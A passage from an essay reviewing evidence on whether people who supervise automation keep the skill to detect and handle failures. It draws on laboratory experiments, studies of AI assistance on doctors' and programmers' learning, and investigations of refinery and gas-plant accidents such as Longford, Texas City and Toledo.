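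The criticism is persuasive about rules that would prevent useful improvisation, such as Chemitech's vacuum reserve. But some differences between Chemitech's shifts were probably just worse practice. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that organizations should keep variation within acceptable limits but do not explain how to set those limits. Their main practical suggestion is to ask workers why they do things as they do and which of the organization's demands they find stupidest. These questions may reveal a bad procedure but are less likely to reveal a dangerous habit that everyone on a shift considers normal.

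### A supervisor whose skills never fade

If an operator's manual skill and knowledge of the process never deteriorated, some of the problems Bainbridge describes would disappear, but others would remain.

| Premise | If skills never faded |
|---|---|
| Designers leave people the tasks they could not automate | Still holds |
| Manual control becomes clumsy without use | Disappears |
| Knowledge of the process fades, or never forms | Disappears |
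| A picture of the current state takes time to build | Still holds, though active monitoring can supply part of it |
| People miss rare events during long watches | Still holds in a weaker form |
| Nobody can check in real time a machine that decides better | Still holds where results are slow or hard to judge |

The two problems that disappear are the ones that practice, on the plant or on a simulator, is meant to address. Bainbridge recommended both kinds of practice, but noted that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault. The other four problems depend more on how the company designed the job and the machine, and on how long the operator has to respond.

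Skill can reduce some of the problems it cannot remove. An operator who knows the process well will work out its current state faster than a novice and have a better idea of where to look for trouble. But skill cannot supply information that the machine does not give. Strauch describes pilots who crashed at San Francisco in 2013 after the system controlling their airspeed changed mode and stopped controlling it. Only a small visual cue showed the change, and the manufacturer had not told its customers that this could happen. More practice at flying by hand might have helped the pilots recover once they noticed the low speed, but it would not have shown them that they now had to control the speed themselves.

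## Whether people who no longer do the work can still supervise it

Zuboff thought data, education and practice at the screen could replace experience at the equipment. The operators Böhle and Rose studied thought nothing could replace it. Bainbridge expected supervisors to get worse at stepping in even if they had once been good at the job. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested parts of these claims in laboratories and simulators, mostly on students and airline pilots. Recent studies of doctors and programmers who work with AI add to this evidence.

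An operator who takes over an overheating reactor may make things worse for several reasons. Someone hired in 1970 may have forgotten how to cool the reactor by hand, while someone hired in 1995 may never have learned. Either of them may know reactors well but not know that a colleague closed a cooling valve an hour ago. A refresher may help only the operator who has forgotten the skill, and one who has lost track of events needs a better display or handover. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that a person can have the skill and the facts and still defer to the machine.

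### Noticing failures after controlling the system

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested whether people who have controlled a system are better at noticing its failures when they later only watch it. Of the eighteen participants, some used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target on a screen, and others watched a simulated autopilot steer it. The computer occasionally changed how the cursor responded, which made it harder to keep on target, and participants pulled a trigger when they noticed a change.

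An earlier report of what appears to be the same experiment, by Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, describes three groups of students. One group steered for three days and then watched for three. Another watched first and then steered, and a control group watched on all six days. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into one score:

score = 10·A − t

Here *A* runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, and *t* is the response time in seconds, so a person who guesses after five seconds scores 0.

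People who steered detected the changes faster and more accurately than people who watched. After three days of steering, people were reliably better at watching than those who had just begun to watch. Familiarity with the laboratory doesn't explain this, because the control group did no better in its second three days than in its first three. Watching first gave people only a small advantage when they later steered, and it was gone after a day.

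This supports Bainbridge and Perby, who both thought that controlling a process teaches people something they can use when supervising it. It gives less support to the idea that this knowledge comes through the senses, since the students never touched anything except a joystick. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a related experiment in which Kessel and Wickens removed the joystick's resistance because they suspected that people felt the failures through their hands. Detection got no worse. Trying a movement and seeing what happened may have helped people more, and an operator can do that from a control room.

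However, the students saw about five failures in each trial of two and a half minutes, while a plant operator may wait months for one. They also began watching right after they finished steering, so they had no time to forget. The experiment therefore can't show whether a former operator keeps the advantage for ten years.

Other experiments conflict on whether people notice more while they are controlling something. Gawron describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The pilots took longer to detect a failure when they were flying the affected axis by hand, and they missed failures only then. In a later experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they handled the engine task manually and less than 40% when they monitored automation doing it.

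Gawron calls the research "sparse and contradictory" but finds William Rouse's 1981 explanation plausible. Rouse suggested that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them direct cues and leaves them enough attention to use the cues. A blind landing in gusty wind leaves pilots very little attention to spare. Ephrath and Curry's result is also consistent with past experience being helpful, because all their pilots were professionals. Their result suggests that an operator who is busy controlling one vessel by hand may miss trouble in another.

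How often people miss a failure also depends on the kind of failure. Gawron reports a 1968 simulator study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures where the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 where it drifted steadily off. When the autopilot stopped working, pilots had little to see at first, much as slow scaling in a cooling jacket leaves the reactor's temperature reading unchanged. Pilots missed fewer failures when they had a warning light.

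### Taking over after watching

An operator who notices a failure still has to recover from it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes how people who have been out of the loop may do this badly, either because they have lost manual skill or because they have lost situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the system is doing now and where it is heading.

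Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how losing track of the situation affects people who have to take over from automation. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made it fail. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers thought people had most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working things out to passively receiving information. The loss was smaller when people kept more control. Skills have little time to fade during a laboratory experiment, so this is fairly good evidence that losing track of the situation can by itself slow a take-over.

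In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation worked and to make things worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

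They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a correlation that runs from +1, if more automation always went with better performance, to −1, if it always went with worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. Only nine experiments had measured performance after a breakdown, and five of them found the expected harm. Because the correlations are based on ranks, they show how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not by how much.

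The trade-off looked steeper when automation chose what to do as well as gathering and analysing information. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90, although the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also found that people recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. For example, if a system reports that the cooling jacket is probably coated with scale, the operator still has to decide what to do about it. The operator has less reason to work out what is happening if the system also cuts the feed.

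Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that 14 of the 18 experiments had used only students. One of the other four tested air traffic controllers, and more automation made no difference to how well they coped with a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the effect might apply only to simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

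*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator of a power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures with varying amounts of computer help. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve failed to close while the computer system that helped crews with their procedures kept working. They also objected that, to measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked crews which readings were important, not what those readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have been too small to detect a difference. The operators also reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased.

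The reply is convincing about the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation. But operators also deal with leaking tanks and stuck valves while their computers work normally. For these faults, the nuclear experiment is better evidence than student experiments in which the aid breaks down. It suggests that automation can help professionals manage a fault in the plant. It remains unknown whether the same crews would have coped if the computer had given them a wrong procedure.

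### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had stopped using a skill. They measured the loss of skill in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores vary. Right after training, people had lost almost nothing (0.01). After more than a year without practice, they had lost 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put an average performer behind about 92% of people fresh from training. But only about 2% of the results came from gaps that long. People lost less skill on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and less speed than accuracy.

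*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on much more evidence, 1,344 results from 457 reports, but covers only skills with a physical component. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. For instance, if training had raised someone's success rate from 60% to 90%, it would fall to about 75% after 6.5 months.

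These averages cover very different tasks and don't give a figure for running a reactor. But Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) mention chemical operators, along with astronauts and army riflemen, among the groups whose procedural skills researchers had seen decay. They wrote that the loss was significant within a few weeks for many tasks.

Most operators in an automated plant, though, still do some parts of the job while the automation does others. Airline pilots work the same way, so they are a closer comparison than people who have stopped using a skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with the autopilot, by hand, and by hand from raw instrument data. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers measured the share of tasks in which a pilot made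 a serious error in speed, altitude or course.

*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This agrees with Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

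Bainbridge worried about both kinds of skill. If operators resemble these pilots, someone who takes over a reactor may still adjust the cooling valve smoothly but struggle to work out where the heat is coming from. That would be the more serious loss, because much of operator judgment is noticing and diagnosing problems. However, Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots years earlier, so some may have lost the ability to keep track of their position without a map, while others may have relied on map displays for so long that they never developed it.

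Recent practice seems to matter for hand-flying too. Gan and Gan describe a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), who had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. How much a pilot had flown recently predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This can be consistent with Casner and colleagues' findings, since pilots can remain competent overall and still differ in precision. The result counts against relying on veterans simply because they learned the job before automation. But pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, so the study doesn't prove that practice caused the difference.

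### Detecting errors and learning with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can analyse the picture and point out suspicious spots. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several medical centres that introduced this kind of AI. According to Gan and Gan, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before the change, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards.

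Few studies come closer to measuring what happens to a supervisor's own judgment, because the doctors were doing real work and the researchers looked at how they performed without the AI. The AI's role was similar to that of a plant's alarms. Gan and Gan point out that an observational study alone cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. For example, if doctors used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The doctors may also have searched less carefully while still knowing what to look for. Someone who has lost only the habit of searching carefully might recover much faster than someone who can no longer recognize an adenoma.

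Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied skills that people had not yet acquired. In a randomized trial described by the AI company Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers had 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. They worked with or without an AI assistant that could produce the correct code. The researchers designed the task to resemble learning a new tool from a self-guided tutorial. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

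The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill a supervisor most needs. Engineers without AI had run into more errors while coding, and the researchers suspected that fixing these had taught them how to debug.

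The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
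| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the engineers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. So using AI did not necessarily prevent people from learning, and asking about concepts took no longer than handing over the coding partway through. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may already have been stronger programmers or more curious. Only two people generated code and then asked about it, which is far too few to establish that this method is best.

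An older experiment in Gawron's review gives better evidence that the way people use an aid matters, because the researchers decided what kind of help each person got. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) had 30 maritime students diagnose disturbances in a ship's systems. Some had to enter readings before the computer gave its advice, while others had a fully automated system that gave the same advice. The students with the automated system took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed the help, the students who had entered the readings themselves worked through the problems more methodically.

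*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. People improved less when the help replaced their own reasoning. Because the study also tested people beforehand, this result is more informative than one from a single quiz, but all the testing was short-term.

A much longer study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. It treats a certain pattern in their practice records as a sign of AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower improvement, except among users linked to the teams for two major international contests. The paper suggests that qualifying for these contests selects for people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. If so, a company could not tell from its employees'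 AI-assisted work which of them were still learning.

All three recent studies of learning are about skills that may never form, while Budzyń and colleagues' colonoscopy study is about doctors who had been finding adenomas without AI. A workplace could have both problems if its experienced staff slowly lose the ability to detect errors and its recruits never acquire it. But a lower score on a quiz a few minutes after using a new library doesn't show that someone will be a poor supervisor five years later, and Anthropic acknowledges that the trial leaves this open.

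### Following supervisors for years

No study has followed supervisors for years, recording how much of the work they still do themselves and repeatedly testing how well they detect failures without help. Experiments with students last days at most. Casner and colleagues tested pilots once. The colonoscopy study compared detection rates before and after AI was introduced but did not establish that a change in practice caused the difference. The Codeforces study covers eight years but concerns people who write programs, not people who supervise them.

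*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) offers one reason for the gap. Most current data on AI at work shows how workers use the skills they already have. It is much harder to tell whether they are forming new ones, because that requires testing them without the AI, and companies have little reason to do so while the work is going well.

Gan and Gan propose a study combining work records with repeated tests. In a plant, researchers could log how often each operator ran the process by hand and test everyone on a simulator twice a year with unfamiliar faults. They could give some operators half an hour to study the plant's current state before each fault. If this removed most of the difference between operators who had been controlling the process and those who had been watching it, the watchers' main problem would be that they had lost track of the situation. If veterans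 improved quickly after a refresher but recruits did not, the recruits probably never had the skill. If recruits who had used only screens eventually diagnosed faults as well as veterans, Zuboff would have been right that people can learn to understand a process without running it by hand.

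## What major plant accidents show about operators' understanding

Accident investigations cover some of what experiments leave out. They involve working operators, often with many years at the same plant, and investigators can trace an accident back to decisions the company made years earlier. But companies and official investigators often interpret the same mistake differently. They may conclude that operators did not understand the process well enough, or that competent people lacked accurate information, enough colleagues or the authority to stop the process.

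### A shut valve at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators kept running the catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The control system showed the outlet valve on one of its vessels as open, but the valve was shut, so liquid flowed in and could not get out. The liquid backed up, escaped into the pipework that carries waste gas to the flare, and broke out of a pipe there. Its vapour exploded about five hours after the storm. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators reportedly faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

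An operator in the control room could find the fault only by doubting the valve indication. If the valve was open, as indicated, liquid should have been reaching the next vessel. Someone who could see both vessels on one display page might have noticed the contradiction, but HSE's summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists among the failures control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process. Nimmo had complained of the same narrow view in early screen-based control rooms.

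HSE also criticized poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators may have tried to keep it running out of poor judgment, or because they thought the refinery expected them to.

### What nobody knew at Longford

Esso's Gas Plant 1 at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, washed natural gas with oil to remove heavier hydrocarbons. The fresh oil, called lean oil, also heated parts of the plant. On 25 September 1998, a disruption stopped the flow of warm lean oil for an extended period. According to BTW Media, a news site, cold liquids then chilled a heat exchanger far below the temperatures it was designed for, and the exchanger cracked when warm oil returned. Steel can become brittle when very cold and break suddenly instead of stretching.

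The escaping gas caught fire, killing two workers and injuring eight. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the loss of gas supplies affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses.

Once the exchanger was cold enough, restoring the lost warm oil was the most dangerous thing to do, even though it looks like the obvious repair. Operators who did not know how cold was too cold could not recognize the danger from a temperature reading, however accurate.

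Esso told the Royal Commission into the explosion at its gas plant that James Ward, the panel operator on duty, should have recognized the danger. The other control operators occupied the plant in protest, according to Marshall (1999) in *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion*. The Commission rejected Esso's argument and attributed the accident mainly to "the failure of Esso to equip its employees with appropriate knowledge", as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet that reproduced parts of the findings. The plant's operating procedures did not mention the importance of keeping lean oil flowing, which the Commission considered fundamental. Supervisors and higher management also lacked the appropriate knowledge.

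Long experience had not given the operators this knowledge, though Ward had worked for Esso for 19 years. *Gas commission highlights safety problems* (Spindler, 1999) reports testimony from another control room operator, Grant Cummings, that in 17 years nobody had told him to read the plant's manuals or taught him the lowest safe temperatures for its equipment. Working with a plant may not teach operators everything they need to know, because an exchanger may get dangerously cold only once in a career.

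The engineers, who were best placed to teach operators about such a rare event, had left the plant. Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, notes that they moved to Melbourne in 1992 and that operators took on more troubleshooting between 1993 and 1997. Each 12-hour shift had one supervisor. According to Lloyd's Market Association (2025), the move took away operators' easy access to engineering expertise and left engineers knowing less about how the plant ran. The move made it less likely that anyone present would know the risk, though nobody can prove that an engineer on site would have stopped the oil from returning.

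Esso had also never carried out a hazard and operability study of Gas Plant 1, the oldest of the three at the site. In such a study, a team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure departed from normal, for example if the warm oil stopped flowing.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who gave expert evidence to the Commission, made Longford a standard case against blaming operators. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) summarizes his argument that companies often attribute major accidents to operator error when the larger causes lie in training, operating plans and hazard analysis. The argument is convincing here. The operators did not understand the process, and Hopkins was explaining why.

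### A falling level at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were starting up a tower that separates lighter from heavier liquids. They pumped in liquid and heated it but left the tower's drain valve closed for more than three hours, contrary to the start-up procedure. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid escaped through a drum that vented to the open air. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

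The level reading in the control room fell while the tower was filling. The reading depended on the density of the liquid, and someone had set the instrument for the wrong density. The glass gauge on the tower was too dirty to read, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

Even so, the operators had one way to catch the error, which was to compare what went in with what came out:

change in liquid held = liquid in − liquid out

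If 100 barrels an hour flow into a tower and none flow out, it holds 300 more barrels after three hours, whatever the gauge shows. An operator who understands this may still not think to do the sum when the gauge gives a plausible number and nothing on the screen suggests a problem. The BP operators had also been working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (2007), and the CSB thought fatigue had contributed to leaving the valve closed. The agency later recommended that BP show operators the balance of flows on a screen.

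BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* emphasized the operators' role. It stated that the board operator overfilled and overheated the tower without understanding that this would contribute to high pressure. It also stated that outside operators controlled the pressure with a local workaround without understanding its implications, and that supervisors did not check that operators were following the right procedure. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that the company's final report again gave personnel failures a major role.

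CSB investigators found that nobody should have started the tower while its level indicator, level alarm and control valve were faulty, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005). In its final report, the CSB blamed organizational and safety deficiencies at every level of BP.

The two accounts mostly agree on what the operators did, and differ mainly in how far back they look for the cause. BP had an obvious interest in not looking too far. The CSB is independent, but it tends to look further back because its job is to recommend changes, and a better level alarm is easier to recommend than a more perceptive operator.

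### Twenty-four hours at Toledo

The fullest record comes from a BP-operated refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) uses radio recordings, instrument data and interviews to reconstruct the day before a fire that killed two brothers.

At about 7:10 p.m. on 19 September 2022, a board operator partly closed a valve to send more water to another unit. Water built up in a drum that collected naphtha, a light and highly flammable liquid, from the top of the tower that separates crude oil. The water reading climbed to 69% and stopped. At that reading, water was already spilling into the naphtha. The refinery had replaced the instrument during a recent maintenance shutdown, and nobody had told the operators that the drum now overflowed at a reading of 69% instead of 100%.

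The water raised the pressure in equipment downstream. The next morning, a relief valve there began opening and closing so violently that the piping shook. An outside operator warned over the radio, "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this." At 7:48, operators at the scene asked to route the flow around the shaking section. The coordinator in the control room was trying to reduce the pressure in other ways and did not agree until 7:55. By then a leak had started beside the bypass valve, and nobody could reach the valve. A drain pipe broke off at 8:12.

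In this accident, people standing beside the equipment understood the danger before the person watching the screens did, as Böhle and Rose's operators would have expected. But they waited for permission, even though some of the refinery's written procedures allowed any qualified operator to shut a unit down. People may be reluctant to use that authority when they know a colleague in the control room is still working on the problem.

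The leak did not ignite, but it forced operators to shut down the unit that normally took most of the naphtha and to bypass a gas-treating plant that took some of the rest. The crude tower then became unstable, and its pressure rose too high 11 times that day. Between about 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers considered shutting the tower down or stopping its feed, but decided to keep it running. One of them summarized the meeting in an email but never sent it. The night shift coordinator had never seen the refinery run in this state, and told the CSB he "had no technical guidance on how to operate it."

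One board operator normally ran this part of the refinery, but two were working that night. The regular operator had worked there alone for less than a month, and a colleague with six years' experience had come in to help. To reduce the naphtha, one of them removed all the light crude, about a third of the tower's feed, in roughly 15 minutes. This sudden change upset the tower, and the collecting drum went from 65% to 89% full in less than two minutes.

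The board operators decided to send the naphtha to the bypassed gas-treating plant, which they thought could store it. The night shift did not know that the day shift had closed a valve at the bottom of the plant's main tower. The closed valve made the tower fill faster. The bypass also left an open path from the tower to a drum that supplied gas to the refinery's furnaces and was supposed to contain only gas. Naphtha began pouring into the drum at about 6:09 p.m.

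A board operator saw the drum's alarm and radioed the outside operators to drain it as fast as they could. The operators believed it contained a water solution that the refinery used to clean gas, because that was what they usually found there. Naphtha was entering at about 18,700 barrels a day, and the line to the flare could remove only about 9,800. Ben and Max Morrissey, an outside operator and a trainee, opened more valves and released the liquid onto the ground. They wore breathing apparatus, which would have protected them from the toxic gas in the water solution. The vapour caught fire at 6:46 and killed them. Eighteen minutes later, a board operator realized where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve.

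The instruments offered a clue to what was in the drum, although an operator would have needed to know how they worked. One meter measured the weight of the liquid above it and converted this to a height, assuming a liquid about as dense as water:

reading = true level × (density of the liquid ÷ density the meter assumes)

The engineers had calibrated the weight-based meter for a density of 0.998, but naphtha has a density of about 0.72. The meter should have read about 72% when naphtha covered its whole range, but it levelled off at around 67%. A radar instrument that did not depend on density showed the same range as full. Someone who understood both instruments could have inferred from the disagreement that the drum probably contained something lighter than water. Later that evening, the outside operators opened a small valve on the weight-based meter, and its reading fell to zero, as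 if the drum were empty. The new owner has since added an alarm that sounds when the two instruments' readings differ.

Training had not prepared the operators for much of this. The CSB found that board operators often qualified for the job with little or no experience of handling upsets, and that the refinery had no simulator for the crude tower. After the fire, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration warned BP that rotating operators among several positions could reduce their expertise in the unit they first qualified on, though it did not show that rotation caused any particular mistake at Toledo. At Chemitech, by contrast, operators kept up their skill at manual control by rotating between jobs. Rotation can have both effects, because operators who move between jobs see more of the plant but spend less time in each part of it.

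### What an alarm flood does

These operators were all watching busy screens, unlike the quiet ones that worried Bainbridge when she wrote about vigilance. At Toledo, the console recorded 3,712 alarms in the twelve hours up to the fire, or about 52 every ten minutes. Industry guidance puts the most a person can handle at about 10 in the same period. On the night shift, the rate ranged from 24 to 281 every ten minutes, with a new alarm about every two seconds at the peak.

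Alarms of this kind can delay a response. The alarm for high liquid in the fuel gas drum came at 6:10, but the board operator did not radio anyone for six or seven minutes. The console recorded 55 alarms in that time. The drum's alarm was coloured to show high priority, but this was little help to the operator, who described himself as "feeling very overwhelmed". Naphtha took about 11 minutes to get from the drum's inlet to the first furnace, so the delay used up more than half the time available.

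A flood of alarms can also make a long-running problem seem ordinary. The tower's high-pressure alarm stayed on for roughly eight hours. An alarm that has been on that long doesn't alert an operator to a new rise in pressure. One board operator thought the evening's events were a "normal upset".

It is harder to show that fewer alarms would have prevented the fire. Severe upsets produce more alarms, so most bad accidents will involve a flood of alarms even if the alarms do little to cause them. The CSB concluded only that less overloaded operators might have identified the source of the naphtha. The delay before the radio call is good evidence for this, since the operator had the information but too little time to read it. But the board operators took another three-quarters of an hour after that call to find the source. They had opened the valve themselves, but to trace the naphtha back to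 it, they had to realize that the gas-treating plant could overflow into the fuel gas drum. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think of this, but they would still have had to work out the route themselves.

The console also lacked an important alarm. At 6:39, seven minutes before the fire, a gas detector near the drum measured enough vapour to burn. Its siren sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room, where the reading appeared only as a number. Simply cutting the number of alarms could make such omissions more common. Toledo's new owner now tracks alarm floods on its consoles, and the CSB has closed its recommendation on the subject.

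### Lost skill or poor information

One way to compare the two readings is to imagine the operators with accurate information but the same understanding, and then with the same instruments but a better understanding.

| Accident | With accurate information | With better understanding | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven | They would have known the valve was shut | They might have doubted the valve indication, but had no overview to check it against | Poor information and organization |
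| Longford | Little change, since they did not know which temperatures were dangerous | They could have kept warm oil out of the cold exchanger | Missing understanding, which the company had failed to provide |
| Texas City | They would have seen the tower filling | They might have worked out that the level could not be falling | Poor information more than missing understanding |
| Toledo | They would have known that the drum held naphtha | They might have traced it to the valve they had opened | Both |

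These judgments are guesses about what would have happened under different conditions. The one about Milford Haven is the least certain, because a very skilled operator might have found a way to check the valve. But the cases clearly differ. Better screens would have done little for Longford's operators, whereas Toledo's night shift could not have known from experience alone that the day shift had closed a particular valve.

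"Lost skill" is also too simple a name for the first reading, because the evidence does not identify anyone who once understood the crucial danger and then forgot it after a machine took over the work. Longford's operators had never learned about brittle steel, and Toledo's newest board operator had hardly begun to learn the job. They resemble the later generation Bainbridge described, who never acquire the knowledge, more than her experts whose skills fade from disuse. At Longford, automation may not have caused even this lack of knowledge, since the plant was thirty years old and the training Cummings described would have been inadequate for someone who turned every valve by hand.

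An accident can result from both organizational failures and operators' lack of understanding, as the Royal Commission found at Longford. A company that addresses only the lack of understanding may retrain one operator and leave the engineers in Melbourne. If it addresses only the organizational failures, it may reorganize without checking whether operators now know what to do.

Automation might have prevented the fire at Toledo regardless of what the operators knew. During the gas-treating plant's design in 2016, the hazard review team considered a control that would close the naphtha valve when the tower's level got too high. The team judged it good design but not necessary, and the refinery relied partly on operators responding to alarms instead. The CSB's report quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who finds it ironic that companies assume in their risk assessments that operators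 will behave correctly, then blame them for accidents. Bainbridge described designers leaving people the tasks they could not automate, but Toledo's designers probably could have automated closing the valve.

### Upsets that leave no report

All four accidents became famous because operators failed to stop them. When an operator notices and fixes a drifting sensor, the only record may be a line in the shift log. Accident reports are therefore a biased sample of what operators do with a given level of skill or quality of information.

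In November 2019, after the Toledo refinery lost steam pressure, a board operator opened the same valve for the same reason, to relieve the same collecting drum. Naphtha overflowed along the same path into the fuel gas drum. This time, operators found the cause and closed the valve before naphtha reached the furnaces. BP investigated but added no automatic safeguard against a repeat, and did not effectively tell its board operators what had happened.

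The 2019 crew may have succeeded because they understood the piping better or had more experienced colleagues. They also had more time, because the valve at the bottom of the gas-treating plant's tower was open in 2019 and closed in 2022. Nobody can say how much skill contributed without comparing the two crews' experience and alarms. Still, the 2019 crew's success shows that operators at this refinery could diagnose such an overflow, though someone who knew only about the fire might conclude otherwise.

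A simple calculation shows how much the missing cases matter. Suppose investigators study ten accidents and find an alarm flood in nine. To know whether floods make accidents more likely, they also need the upsets that operators corrected:

risk of an accident = accidents ÷ (accidents + corrected upsets)

The ten accident reports, nine of which involve a flood, can't show whether floods go with a higher risk of an accident, because that also depends on how many corrected upsets involved a flood. If there were 1,000 corrected upsets and 900 involved a flood, the risk would be about 1% both with a flood (9 in 909) and without one (1 in 101). If only 300 involved a flood, the risk would be about 3% with a flood (9 in 309) and about 0.14% without one (1 in 701), a difference of about twenty times.

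Studying only accidents can also make experience look less valuable than it is. If experienced operators correct most of the faults they meet, the accidents that remain will include many that experience could not have prevented. Poor displays may likewise look harmless as long as good operators make up for them. The nuclear operators who adapted their screens made up for poor displays every day, and this work would not have appeared in accident reports.

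A record without accidents can mislead companies too. BP had not investigated earlier abnormal start-ups of the unit that exploded at Texas City. Because those start-ups ended safely, managers could have taken them as evidence that the operators had the unit's tower under control. But the operators may have been skilful, lucky or unaware that anything was wrong, and finding out which would have required examining the stored readings from those start-ups.

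## Ways plants have tried to preserve understanding, and how well they worked

A company can't infer from a safe record that its operators would cope if the process went wrong, so it has to maintain that ability deliberately. Bainbridge suggested several ways to do this in 1983, but as ideas for discussion that she hadn't tested. A Norwegian paper mill had taken a different approach in the 1960s by redesigning its operators' jobs. Most of these measures protect one part of operator judgment and do little for the others.

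### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge's simplest proposal was that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. This would keep up their sense of timing, make them think about how the process behaves and give them a recent picture of its state. She expected some people to find the idea laughable, perhaps because manual control costs money. Suppose a plant makes $1 million of product a day, operators run it by hand for half an hour in each of two 12-hour shifts, and manual control wastes 2% of the product. Then:

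daily cost = $1,000,000 × (1 hour ÷ 24 hours) × 0.02 ≈ $833

That comes to about $300,000 a year, for a benefit that doesn't appear in the accounts unless something goes wrong. In a plant full of dangerous materials, a clumsy operator could also cause the kind of upset the practice was meant to prepare them for.

Where hands-on practice is impossible, Bainbridge thought companies had to provide simulators. A crude simulator can teach people how the process generally behaves, and still pictures of a control panel are enough for learning to recognize some faults. If a fault appears only as a change over time, trainees need a simulator with a changing display. Learning to react quickly and accurately requires an expensive simulator that closely copies the plant.

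Trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has imagined, but they can surprise operators with known rare faults. Bainbridge wanted them to teach general strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. If a reactor is overheating, for example, an operator might first confirm the temperature on a second instrument, then ask whether the reactor is making more heat or losing less. This helps with diagnosis even when the cause is new, but only if the operator knows enough about the reactor to tell which is happening.

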